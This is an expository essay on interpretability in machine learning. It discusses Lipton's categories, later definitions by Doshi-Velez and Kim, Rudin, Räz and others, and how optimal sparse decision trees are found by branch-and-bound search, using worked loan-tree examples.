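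The loan tree with four leaves passes this test easily. For larger trees, as Lipton pointed out in 2018, the result depends on whether one measures the size of the model or the work needed for a prediction. He therefore suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes. A full tree of depth 15 has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves and 32,767 questions, which would fill more than 650 pages at 50 questions to a page. A single prediction takes only 15 questions, which a person could answer in a few minutes. A loan officer could check why one applicant was refused, but she couldn't read through the whole tree to find out whether its predictions are odd for some group of applicants. In a linear model, both measures grow with the number of features. With 1,000 features, there are 1,000 weights to read and 1,000 products to add up for each prediction.

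The same distinction affects his comparison with neural networks. A small network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has 10 × 5 + 5 = 55 connection weights and six constants, so it is much smaller than the tree of depth 15. But it needs 55 multiplications to make one prediction, while the tree needs only 15 comparisons.

In 2016 Lipton wrote that deep trees were no more interpretable than deep neural networks. That is wrong if what matters is the work needed to follow one prediction, since 15 questions are far easier to follow than the millions of multiplications in a large network. In 2018 he wrote that deep trees could be less transparent than compact neural networks, which is true if transparency is judged by size. Some later measures of simulatability ignore how few steps a tree needs for one prediction. *Decision complexity*, a measure from *Learning Optimal Fair Classification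 Trees* (2022), counts every node of a tree and every connection in a network, so a full tree with 15 levels of questions would score 65,535 and a small network with 55 connections would score 55.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation in a model have an intuitive explanation, as when a question in a tree picks out "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Size doesn't matter, so the tree of depth 15 could pass if all its questions were in plain words, while a tree with four leaves would fail if one of its questions was whether "component 7" was above 0.31. Lipton notes that the requirement disqualifies some models with anonymous or highly engineered features.

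Lipton also warns against taking the parts of a model at face value. His example is a linear model that predicts flu. The weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 800 of 1,000 older people are vaccinated, but only 200 of 1,000 younger people.

| | Flu risk if vaccinated | Flu risk if not vaccinated |
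|---|---|---|
| Older people | 20% | 25% |
| Younger people | 5% | 10% |
| Everyone | 17% | 13% |

Vaccinated people have a lower risk of flu in both age groups, but a higher risk overall because most of them are old. A linear model that uses only vaccination adds 4 percentage points to a vaccinated person's risk. If the model also has a feature for age, it subtracts 5 points. Each weight is what its model uses, and both look easy to read, but someone who read the first as the vaccine's effect would conclude that the vaccine raises the risk of flu.

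A tree has the same problem. If it splits only on vaccination, the vaccinated leaf has the higher risk. If it splits on age first and then on vaccination, the vaccinated leaf has the lower risk on both branches. So plain wording makes it clear what a split tests, but not why the result is associated with the outcome.

Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. For linear models, Lipton says, people understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will reach a unique solution. For ordinary linear regression, this requires that no feature be an exact combination of the others. In 2018 he saw nothing comparable for deep neural networks, whose training worked well in practice but was not guaranteed to work on a new problem.

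Lipton doesn't apply this test to trees, and they would get a mixed result. The greedy method is easy to follow, always stops, and produces the same tree from the same data if it breaks ties by a fixed rule. But it may miss a better tree, and the trees it grows are unstable.

The table applies all three tests to several models.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
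|---|---|---|---|
| Loan tree with four leaves | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Full tree of depth 15, plain features | One prediction, but not the whole model | Yes | Partly |
| Tree with four leaves, anonymous features | Yes | No | Partly |
| Linear regression, 10,000 plain features | No | Yes, but weights are easy to misread | Yes |
| Deep neural network on raw data | No | Inputs only | No |

### Explanations produced after training

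The 2018 version of the paper describes four kinds of post-hoc interpretation: text, visualization, local explanation and explanation by example. The earliest version treats local explanations of images as a form of visualization.

Lipton describes text explanations that are written by a separate model. In a system by Krening and colleagues, one model chooses actions and a second, trained to reproduce explanations given by human players, puts the first model's strategy into words. These explanations could therefore sound plausible but have little to do with why the first model acted as it did. McAuley and Leskovec linked the words and the predictions more closely, in a recommender system whose hidden factors helped to predict both a user's ratings and the words in product reviews. They used the words most typical of those factors to explain a recommendation.

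Visualizations give a rough idea of what a network has learned. Mordvintsev and colleagues altered an image to strengthen the response of chosen units in an image classifier. For some units, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training data contained many photographs of animals.

In the *Communications of the ACM* version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton adds that neither written nor visual explanations had a rigorous standard of correctness. Researchers sometimes avoided the issue by asking people which explanation they preferred, but people may prefer a clear, false explanation to a complicated, true one.

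Local explanations, such as saliency maps and LIME, describe a model's behaviour near one input. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map. He also has doubts about LIME, which the 2017 revision had described without criticism. Unlike saliency maps, LIME works on models whose outputs don't change smoothly with their inputs, but people mostly use it on models whose outputs do. For images, its result may also depend on how someone divides the picture into patches, and nobody can say which division is right without a defined objective.

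An explanation by example shows past cases that the model treats as similar to the new one. For a neural network, these may be cases that produce similar activity in its hidden layers. Lipton compares this to the way doctors refer to case studies to support a treatment.

An explanation by example can be useful even for a readable model. In the loan example, the applicant with low debts and a missed payment reaches a leaf that predicts default. The simplest explanation by example would list the past applicants in that leaf, and there is only one. The path through the tree fully describes how the tree reached its prediction, but it doesn't show that only one past case supports it.

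According to Lipton, people's explanations of their own decisions are also post-hoc. Nobody can step through the calculations in a brain, and the process that produces a decision may be separate from the one that explains it. Humans are therefore both interpretable and black boxes by these definitions, which is a problem for anyone who says that humans are interpretable and black boxes are not.

In 2017, Lipton replied to people who think it unreasonable to ask machines for explanations when human decisions aren't interpretable either. He wrote that this view "tramples on common sense". Conference speakers can say why they submitted their papers and how they expected that to lead to a trip to California, and people who deny that humans can explain themselves still ask others for their reasons.

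He then compares a linear model, which is simple but doesn't explain what processes in the world its predictions depend on, with a person, who is complex but can often explain a good deal about the world. Lipton complains that both sides were arguing about whether humans and machines are interpretable without having chosen a meaning for "interpretable".

### How well his conclusions hold up

Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks, and he asks researchers to say which definition of interpretability they are using. He also warns that transparency can conflict with the broader aims of artificial intelligence and that post-hoc interpretations can mislead.

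Lipton is right about linear models if the comparison is between whole families of models. Nobody can simulate a linear model with 10,000 features, but someone with a calculator could simulate a small neural network. When both models use the same features, though, the linear model is easier to simulate. With 100 features, it has 100 weights, while a standard network with 20 hidden units has 2,000 in its first layer alone.

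Lipton argues that linear models and deep networks often use different features. Deep networks can work with raw or lightly processed data. To perform about as well, a linear model may need elaborate hand-made features, and then its weights no longer have an obvious meaning. He cites a paper he wrote with Kale and Wetzel on medical records over time, in which linear models could approach the performance of recurrent neural networks, which process sequences, only with features of this kind.

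How far that applies elsewhere depends on the data. Rudin claims that simple models are usually as accurate as complicated ones on tables of meaningful features. If so, a lender doesn't need elaborate features, and the linear model keeps its advantage. The network's advantage is also narrower than Lipton suggests. His definition of decomposability covers parameters and calculations as well as inputs, and he accepted in the KDnuggets post that a deep network's individual parameters have no simple explanation.

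Lipton's demand for definitions is the most secure of his four conclusions. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), which he wrote with Jacob Steinhardt, calls interpretability a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's name for a word that packs together several meanings. Papers that seem to discuss the same thing may be about different concepts. A researcher who followed Lipton's advice would replace "this tree is interpretable" with a claim that other people can check, such as "a loan officer can work out any prediction by hand in two minutes".

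Lipton adds that if a model has a form of transparency, researchers can show this directly. They can, for example, prove that training reaches a unique solution. But the claim is too strong for simulatability, because researchers have to test what readers can follow in a reasonable time and can't establish it by counting a tree's leaves.

Lipton warns that developers might win doctors' trust in the short term with transparent models but slow the improvement of health care by giving up predictive power. He also points out that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. Both points assume that transparency reduces accuracy, and he offers no measurements of how often it does. He asks that people who give up accuracy have a better reason than an institution's resistance to new methods. Rudin's proposed ban is compatible with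 this, since it applies only where a readable model performs equally well.

Lipton and Rudin largely agree about post-hoc explanations. Lipton argues that developers who select explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, choose plausible but misleading ones. He supports this with an analogy to college admissions, where praise for an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

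Lipton later became more critical. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked researchers whether deep learning would ever be interpretable. Lipton answered that tests of explanation methods in realistic settings had produced overwhelmingly negative results, and that the economic role of these methods was often "to placate a consumer". He also thought sceptics were choosing not to review papers on the subject, which left supporters to approve one another's work. His short answer cites no experiments. The radiology study that Hatherley and colleagues describe is at least one contrary result, since accuracy was higher when doctors also saw saliency maps.

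### What the ambiguity leaves open

Lipton shows that researchers use "interpretability" to mean several properties, and that a model can have some of them without the others. A few clear cases are enough to show this, though he doesn't count how often it causes confusion.

These properties may still be important, and a precise notion of interpretability may still be worth pursuing. Lipton doesn't claim otherwise, and his own terms are a start on more precise notions. The various meanings may also have something in common. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* acknowledges that a suitcase word can reflect an overarching concept and be useful as an aspiration, although such words cause confusion in technical arguments.

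Fixing a definition can restore part of the old ranking. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) defines interpretability by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about a model's predictions. Under that definition and standard mathematical assumptions, linear and tree-based models are strictly more interpretable than neural networks. This is compatible with Lipton's argument, since he asked for claims with a stated definition, but it concerns how much computation is needed, not how well a person understands the model.

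Rudin can also answer Lipton's criticism by naming the property she wants. A regulator could require a lending model to use at most ten yes-or-no tests per applicant, each on a fact the applicant can check, without using the word "interpretable". That would help someone dispute a refusal. It would be less useful to an auditor looking for discrimination, because a tree that meets this rule could still have 1,024 leaves. The auditor would want a limit on the size of the whole tree.

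The choice between such requirements depends on who needs the model and for what, and Lipton thought researchers were guessing. In 2017 he wrote that they kept repeating that doctors wouldn't accept a black box, but few had asked doctors what they wanted. He proposed bringing doctors and other users into the discussion, then working out which of their demands a supervised model could meet.

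## Definitions of interpretability proposed since 2016

Since Lipton complained that researchers used "interpretability" without defining it, computer scientists, philosophers, actuaries and physicists have proposed definitions. Two loan models make these definitions easier to compare. A lender has 20 features for each applicant. Its small tree, with five leaves and four questions, is the four-leaf loan tree with one question added. Applicants with heavy debts and under five years in the job are now asked whether someone has guaranteed the loan, and the tree predicts repayment if so and default if not. The large tree has 500 leaves and 499 questions, which fill about ten pages. All its questions are in plain words, and no applicant answers more than nine of them. By Lipton's test of simulatability, a person can work through the whole of the small tree but only single predictions of the large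 one.

### Testing what people can do with a model

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it in terms that people understand. Most of their paper is about how to test for interpretability. They complain that researchers had relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers built a useful system and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared that a type of model, such as rule lists, was interpretable and then looked for the best model of that type.

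Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, a lender would give its loan officers a tree and measure whether they catch more wrong decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the study should also measure how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. Such a study tests what the lender cares about, but it is slow and expensive.

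A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, so researchers can recruit non-experts. They might ask people to choose the better of two explanations, to predict the model's output for a given input, or to say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

In a functionally grounded evaluation, researchers score the model on a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, without testing it on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in.

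How well the large tree does could depend on the test. It has a hundred times as many leaves as the small tree, but someone predicting its output for one applicant answers at most nine questions, compared with three for the small tree, so the results might be fairly close. Finding the easiest way to reverse a refusal is much harder with the large tree, because it may have hundreds of leaves that predict repayment, while the small tree has only three.

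Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a huge table with a row for each task and a column for each type of model. One entry might record how well a tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors to identify pneumonia patients under the age of 30. With enough entries, researchers could work out which properties of tasks and models matter. Each entry would need its own experiment, so researchers can't yet use the definition to judge most models. Later experimenters similarly treated interpretability as a latent property that can be observed only through readers' behaviour.

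The table would also need to allow for differences between readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that an expert may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts she knows to a smaller, more opaque one. Yishan Zhou and David Danks make the audience part of the definition, so anyone who calls a tree interpretable must say to whom. A refused applicant can follow her own path through the large tree, and a developer can search all 500 leaves with a short program, but a judge with ten printed pages may be unable to follow it. Including the audience is a sensible way to describe the large tree, but it doesn't settle a dispute in which the lender says its developers understand the tree and the applicant's lawyer says he doesn't.

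Doshi-Velez and Kim want their tests to score only the quality of the explanation, whether that is the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box. But if people are asked which of two explanations they prefer, they may pick one that is clear but false, as Lipton warned. Asking them to predict the model's outputs is safer, because a false explanation will lead them to wrong answers.

### Leaving the definition to each field

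Rudin thinks there can't be an all-purpose definition of interpretability, because people in different fields need different things from a model. She says an interpretable model's form is usually restricted so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know about the field. For example, the predicted risk might have to rise with a certain feature, or the model might have to follow a law of physics. For tables of data she often favours sparsity, citing the psychological estimate that people can handle at most 7 ± 2 things at once.

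The small tree, with four questions, is well within that limit. The large tree exceeds it if one counts all 499 questions, but its longest path has nine, which is just within the limit. Rudin measures a tree's size by its number of leaves, so she would probably ask whether the lender could replace the large tree with a much smaller one. But she accepts a lending model with hundreds of conditions if each refused applicant needs to see only one.

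Rudin's definition is flexible, which makes it easy to weaken. Her scale runs from models in which people can see how all the features work together to models with only a light restriction. For example, a lender could require only that predicted risk never fall as debt rises. A large decision tree might satisfy that rule, and so might a neural network that nobody can read. Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes would therefore depend heavily on who wrote each field's requirements.

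Researchers have tried to write definitions of interpretability for particular fields, including insurance. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) wanted something more definite than Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording. They note that people can explain how neural networks operate in general and still call them black boxes. They define an interpretable pricing model as one that meets a set of requirements specific to the field, chosen so that people can easily understand cause and effect within the model. This means understanding how a driver's age affects the premium, for example, not whether age causes accidents.

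They list six requirements. The model should

- describe exactly how each feature affects the output,
- show which features interact and how,
- rank the features by importance,
- include only features that matter,
- follow known one-way relationships, such as a higher premium for a worse claims record, and
- change its prediction smoothly as certain features change.

A developer can build these into the form of the model or add penalties during training, which then minimises

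average error + ω₁·P₁ + ω₂·P₂ + …

where each P measures how badly the model breaks one requirement and each ω sets how much that counts. Cost-complexity pruning has the same shape, with the number of leaves as its only penalty. For smoothness, Laub and colleagues penalise bends in a feature's curve. If the premiums at three equally spaced ages are 500, 510 and 520, the bend is 520 − 2 × 510 + 500 = 0. If they are 500, 500 and 800, it is 300.

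A five-leaf pricing tree would have trouble meeting the smoothness requirement. If it splits drivers at the age of 25, the premium may drop suddenly on a driver's birthday. A 500-leaf tree can change the premium in smaller steps, so it might be smoother, but it would be far harder to read. Laub and colleagues warn that a tree may stop being interpretable when it involves many variables. However, their sparsity requirement applies to features, and a tree can have 500 leaves while using only a few features.

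The model proposed by Laub and colleagues has a separate neural network for each feature and each chosen pair of features. People can plot what each network contributes, and the definition of interpretability that Laub and colleagues use doesn't require them to understand the individual parameters. A set of neural networks can therefore meet the definition, while a five-leaf tree fails it because the tree's predictions jump. They describe smoothness as a practical requirement, and an insurer may have good reason to reject a tree with sudden jumps. But the jumps don't make the tree harder to understand, because anyone reading it can see exactly where they are.

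### Doing without the word

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that people often want interpretability only as a means to something else, which they could get in other ways. For example, a lender worried that its decision tree discriminates can run the tree on thousands of past applicants and compare the rates of refusal and default in different groups. Nobody has to read the tree, so it can have five leaves or 500. On this view, the lender should state that it wants to avoid discrimination and then choose the best method for doing so.

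Doshi-Velez and Kim give a reason such tests may not be enough. They trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness, meaning that nobody has managed to state the whole goal. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which people can often measure, as in an estimate of a missile's position. A lender can't list every way a model might be unfair, and it won't test for a bias nobody has thought of. Someone reading the small tree could notice that the question about a guarantor favours applicants with rich relatives, but might miss the same question several pages into the large tree.

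Krishnan's approach therefore works well when people can turn their aim into a test, but badly when they are looking for problems they can't yet name. It also has little to offer people who simply want to understand the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim partly agree with her. They don't think a system needs to be interpretable if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied and tested it enough in practice to trust it.

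### Why linear models and trees are easy in different ways

The philosopher Tim Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, starts with models that people already call interpretable and asks what they have in common. He considers only how well someone can understand the trained function, meaning what it predicts across all inputs. He sets aside how training produced the function and whether it describes the world accurately. In his account, people grasp a function to the extent that they can reason about it, see how a change in the input changes the output, or anticipate its general behaviour without calculating. They must be able to teach and check what they have grasped, so a feeling of understanding isn't enough.

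In a linear model, the same change in a feature always has the same effect. If five extra points on the debt ratio add two points to one applicant's risk score, they add two points to everyone's, so a person can learn how the model behaves for one applicant and apply this to all the others. That doesn't work for a tree. In the small tree, a missed payment changes the prediction only for applicants with low debts. The reader has to see how the questions divide up the applicants before looking at the predictions.

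Räz couldn't find a mathematical property that would explain why linear models and small decision trees are both easy to grasp. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth or continuous, and their predictions may rise and then fall as a feature increases. The only functions that are both linear models and trees are those that give everyone the same prediction.

He concludes that interpretability varies along four dimensions. A model becomes harder to grasp as it uses more features, as it gets larger, as the effect of a single feature becomes less linear, and as features interact in larger groups or more complicated ways. The table applies these dimensions to the lender's two trees and to a linear model with the same 20 features.

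| | Linear model | Five-leaf tree | 500-leaf tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 20 | 20 available, 4 used | 20 available, perhaps all used |
| Size | 20 weights and a constant | 4 questions and 5 predictions | 499 questions and 500 predictions |
| Effect of one feature | Straight line | A jump at a threshold | Possibly many jumps |
| Features that interact | None | Up to 3 on a path | Up to 9 on a path |

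The small tree is clearly easier to grasp than the large one. It is harder to compare with the linear model, because the tree is smaller but has jumps and interactions. Räz doesn't think people can reliably combine the four dimensions into one score. Even the number of interacting features can overstate how hard a tree is to grasp, since a chain of yes-or-no questions is a very simple kind of interaction.

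He illustrates the problem with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that combines ideas from linear models and trees. It adds up pieces that are zero on one side of a threshold and linear on the other, and it can multiply pieces to represent interactions. MARS penalises both many variables and many splits when selecting its final model. No theory determines how large one penalty should be relative to the other, so the choice is a practical one.

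Räz agrees with Lipton that interpretability is not one thing, but he denies that this makes it ill-defined. He compares it to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but mathematicians can still check whether a given proof is acceptable. He also accepts Lipton's point that a weight in a linear model can depend heavily on which other features the model includes. But he sees this as a problem with using the model to understand the world, since the weight for vaccination in a flu model, for example, still correctly shows what the model does.

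Räz's account is less helpful to a regulator who has to choose between a linear model with 20 features and a tree with 20 leaves, because it describes how the two differ but doesn't rank them. Räz acknowledges that a strict yes-or-no definition would need a single score and a principled threshold, and he doubts that people can find either.

### A formula for agreement between model and user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer one formal definition for all kinds of model. A model m is interpretable to a user h, given a translation τ into the user's terms, if every input x satisfies

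τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

On the left, the model makes a prediction, and τ translates the result for the user. On the right, τ translates the input, and the user works out the prediction herself. For example, the lender's database might record an applicant as "x₃ = 1, x₇ = 0", and the model's output might be 1. In the loan officer's terms, the applicant has heavy debts and no guarantor, and the prediction is default. The model is completely interpretable to the officer if she would reach its answer for every possible applicant, and partly interpretable if she would do so only for some.

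Checking this directly can take a very long time. If all 20 features were yes-or-no facts, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, possible applicants. The small tree uses only four of the features, so checking 16 combinations is enough. An image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. That is too many for anyone to check, though it is fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe (usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰), contrary to what Barbiero and colleagues write.

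One proposal is to describe inputs with a smaller set of concepts that keeps the information needed for the prediction. Ten yes-or-no concepts, such as "red", have only 1,024 combinations. The translation must also be sound, meaning that a translated word applies to the same objects as the original. For example, "red" can be translated into Latin as *rubrum* but not as *unum*, which means "one".

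The definition puts no limit on the user's effort. If the loan officer may consult the ten printed pages, she can predict every result correctly, so the large tree is as interpretable to her as the small one. With enough time and a calculator, she could also predict the results of a neural network. Barbiero and colleagues say that the definition captures an earlier proposal by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, in which a user must predict a method's results "correctly and efficiently", but the equation has no term for efficiency. They accept that any function is interpretable in principle, though not every user will find it easy to understand. They recommend models with few inputs at each step, which are quicker to check, but the definition does not require this.

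### Structure and meaning

Physicists want correct predictions, but they also want to connect a model to what they already know about nature. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) therefore defines two terms. Interpretability is the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output, and explainability is the ability to connect that understanding to existing knowledge of the subject. Rudin, by contrast, uses "explainable" for black boxes that come with a separate explanation.

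Physicists can interpret the formulas for the density of a dark matter halo at different distances from its centre, because they can see how each parameter changes the curve, but they can't explain why the curve has that shape. Similarly, a lender can follow a question about "component 7" in a small decision tree for loans without knowing what that component has to do with debt.

Gambhir and colleagues say that shallow trees may be both interpretable and explainable. Whether the large tree is explainable depends largely on the data. Their extreme example of an unexplainable model is a look-up table that stores the answer for every training case and can't predict any others. If the lender grew the tree's 500 leaves from only 500 applicants, one per leaf, the tree would be close to such a table. It would still give predictions for new applicants, but each would be based on a single past case.

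The physicists also hold that nobody can interpret a model they can't access, however simple it is. So if the lender kept the small tree secret, it would be completely uninterpretable to applicants, whereas the physicists class ensembles of trees as somewhat interpretable. That makes sense from the applicant's point of view, but it measures secrecy and complexity on the same scale. Rudin treats them separately, which is more useful to a regulator, because publishing the small tree would solve the problem at once, but publishing a forest of 500 trees would not.

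### Where the definitions agree and disagree

None of these proposals counts a model as interpretable just because it is a tree. Rudin, Räz, Barbiero and colleagues, and Gambhir and colleagues all describe interpretability as a matter of degree. Most of the proposals favour smaller models, other things being equal, although Doshi-Velez and Kim allow that an expert may want a larger one.

The definitions disagree most about the 500-leaf tree, which can be completely interpretable under the equation of Barbiero and colleagues but does badly on Räz's dimensions. A five-leaf pricing tree with sudden jumps would satisfy most readers but fail the insurance requirements. The neural networks that meet those requirements would fail Lipton's test of decomposability, because their individual weights have no intuitive meaning. A secret five-leaf tree is uninterpretable under the definition of Gambhir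 and colleagues, but Räz's dimensions don't include secrecy.

The proposals also treat post-hoc explanations differently. Doshi-Velez and Kim would credit a black box with interpretability if its explanation helped people. Barbiero and colleagues require the simpler model that stands in for the black box to match both the black box and the user. People then have more to check when they rely on an explanation, which supports Rudin's preference for reading the model directly.

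Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers can test how quickly and accurately loan officers use a 500-leaf tree, and whether they notice an unfair question in it. But no experiment can show whether a secret five-leaf tree is "uninterpretable" or merely unpublished, because both sides would agree about what the applicant can see.

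## Finding a tree that is both small and accurate

Most of these definitions favour a small tree over a large one, provided the small one predicts well. Greedy growth often produces such a tree, but it can miss one that exists. This affects the argument about black boxes, because when a greedy tree predicts badly, either no small tree would do better or the program failed to find one that would. Researchers have therefore written solvers that search all trees up to some size and try to prove which is best.

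### How greedy growth misses a good tree

Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers. Half earn a monthly wage, and half are paid once a year, after the harvest. Some loans are repaid monthly and others yearly. Borrowers repay when the schedule matches their income and default when it doesn't.

| | Monthly repayments | Yearly repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 25 repay | 25 default |
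| Yearly income | 25 default | 25 repay |

Half of the borrowers default, so Gini impurity is 0.5. Splitting them by income produces two groups, each with 25 people who repaid and 25 who defaulted, so impurity stays at 0.5. Splitting them by repayment schedule instead gives the same result. Yet a tree that uses both splits has four leaves and makes no mistakes. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, because the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two facts is true.

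A greedy program that requires a minimum gain stops at once and misclassifies half the borrowers. Without a minimum, it starts with any irrelevant question that happens to separate the outcomes slightly, such as whether the borrower owns a car. It then has to add both useful questions on each branch, so the tree has eight leaves instead of four. Pruning can't fix this, because it cuts from the bottom and leaves the question about cars at the top.

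Exact exclusive-or patterns are rare in real data, but milder versions cause similar trouble. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer point out in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) that a greedy program may use many questions to undo one bad choice near the top, which makes the tree both less accurate and harder to read. Lin, Zhong and colleagues note in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) that greedy methods give no indication of how far their tree is from the best one, so the user can't easily tell when this has happened.

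### Why the search is hard

The obvious remedy is to try every tree, but there are too many. With 20 yes-or-no features, Hu and colleagues count 8,000 trees of depth one or two and about 941 million of depth three or less. Extending the same count to depth four gives about 8 × 10¹⁸. (They print 9 × 10²⁸, because their formula allows 16 questions at a level that has room for eight.)

In 1976 Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved that constructing an optimal binary decision tree, meaning the one with the shortest paths, is NP-complete. If the conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, no program can solve every such problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

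This result is about trees of any size, but people who want to read a tree want a shallow one. A tree of depth two has at most three questions, so doubling the number of features multiplies the number of possible trees by about 2³, or eight. For depth three, with up to seven questions, the factor is about 128. This growth is steep, but it is still a fixed power of the number of features. Xi He (2025), in *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundation*, cites a similar 2021 result by Ordyniak and Szeider that polynomial time is enough once the tree's size or depth is fixed.

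Hardness proofs also concern the worst case, and real data may be easier. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that general-purpose solvers for one large class of such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

### A charge for every leaf

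Before searching for the best tree, someone has to say what "best" means. A common choice is the score from cost-complexity pruning, with λ in place of α:

score = share of training cases wrong + λ × number of leaves

Pruning uses this objective to choose among pruned versions of one greedy tree, whereas an optimal solver uses it to choose among all allowed trees. The choice of λ can change which tree scores best.

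| Tree | Training error | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 leaves | 20% | **0.24** | 0.22 |
| 12 leaves | 15% | 0.27 | **0.21** |

The larger tree has eight more leaves and an error rate five percentage points lower, so the two trees tie at λ = 0.05/8 = 0.00625. An "optimal" tree is therefore optimal only for a particular λ. Cross-validation can show which λ gives the most accurate predictions, but not how much accuracy a lender should give up so that its loan officers have eight fewer leaves to read.

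The error term also requires choosing how to measure error. If only 2% of applicants default, a tree that predicts repayment for everyone is 98% accurate but identifies no defaulters. Lin and colleagues extended the search to measures that suit such data, including balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defaulters and the share of repayers that the tree classifies correctly.

### Branch and bound

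Branch and bound rules out many trees without building them. In the version by Hu and colleagues, some leaves of an unfinished tree are final, and the program may still split the others.

1. Start with a complete tree, such as the greedy one, and record its score as the one to beat.
2. Take an unfinished tree from a queue.
3. Work out the lowest score that any completion of it could have. To do this, count the mistakes in the final leaves, assume there will be none elsewhere, and add λ for each leaf the tree already has.
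4. If that figure is no lower than the score to beat, discard the unfinished tree and everything that could grow from it.
5. Otherwise, score the tree as it stands, record it if it is the best so far, and add to the queue the trees that result from splitting its open leaves.
6. Stop when the queue is empty. The recorded tree is then optimal.

Suppose there are 1,000 past applicants, λ is 0.01 and the score to beat is 0.24. An unfinished tree has only one question, about debt. Its low-debt leaf is final and misclassifies 230 applicants, while its high-debt leaf can still be split. Even if later questions sorted the high-debt applicants perfectly, the score would be at least 0.23 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.25. After this one calculation, the program can discard every tree that begins this way, possibly millions of them.

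If the final leaf misclassified 215 applicants, the figure would be 0.235, which is low enough for the program to keep the tree. But another question would add at least one leaf and raise the figure to at least 0.245, so the program doesn't need to try any. Another rule uses applicants with identical records but different outcomes. No tree can separate them, so the program can count those with the less common outcome in each group as certain mistakes. When Hu and colleagues switched off their rules one at a time, they found that these last two mattered most, each making the program find the best tree at least a hundred times faster.

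The penalty on leaves also limits which questions an optimal tree can contain. Removing a question that leads directly to two leaves merges them into one and lowers the penalty by λ. If the question corrects fewer than λn of the n training cases, removing it improves the score, so the tree wasn't optimal. With 1,000 applicants and λ = 0.01, each such question in an optimal tree must correct at least 10 of them.

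How many applicants must reach the question for that to be possible? With two outcomes, a single leaf that predicts the commoner one is wrong about at most half its cases. A question that m cases reach can therefore correct at most m/2, so

m/2 ≥ λn, and hence m ≥ 2λn

In the example, the program never needs to split a group of fewer than 20 applicants. This also holds higher up the tree, because each question receives at least as many cases as any question below it. The rule about corrections doesn't extend upwards. In the farming example, the first question corrects nobody, but the complete tree corrects 50 of the 100 borrowers with only three extra leaves. A solver that required every question to bring an immediate improvement would make the same mistake as a greedy method.

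Solvers also save work by reusing answers. The applicants with high debts and a missed payment are the same people whichever question comes first, so the program has to find the best subtree for them only once. If D is a group of cases and d is the depth still available, then

best(D, d) = the smaller of: the score of a single leaf for D; and the lowest value of best(D_yes, d − 1) + best(D_no, d − 1) over all questions

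where D_yes and D_no are the two groups that a question produces. Lin and colleagues' solver, GOSDT, labels each stored answer with the cases it covers instead of the questions that led there. Two different series of questions that pick out the same people then count as one problem.

If the user stops the search early, the solver can still report the gap between the best score found and the lowest remaining bound. If these are 0.24 and 0.23, for example, no tree can improve the score by more than 0.01.

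### From a few features to more than a thousand

Researchers had applied general-purpose optimisation solvers to trees since the 1990s, but the current wave of work began with a 2017 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn. They described a whole tree of limited depth with equations and inequalities, including variables that record which leaf each training case reaches. This makes constraints easy to add, but the problem grows with every training case. Hu and colleagues thought some of the trees in the paper were clearly suboptimal, but they couldn't trace the reason because the code was not public.

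A faster program from 2019, BinOCT, considers only complete trees, in which every path has the same length. Only one of the 429 possible shapes for a tree with eight leaves is complete. On Monk1, a small artificial test problem, BinOCT produced a tree that had two useless questions and was 91% accurate, while Hu and colleagues' program, OSDT, found one that was 100% accurate.

OSDT accepts only yes-or-no features. Given 12 such features for 7,215 people in the ProPublica data on rearrest, it finished in 14.7 seconds. It found the best tree after about one second and spent the rest proving that no other tree was better. In the experiments, greedy trees were often optimal or close to it, so on many datasets the main benefit of the search is the proof that a tree is optimal.

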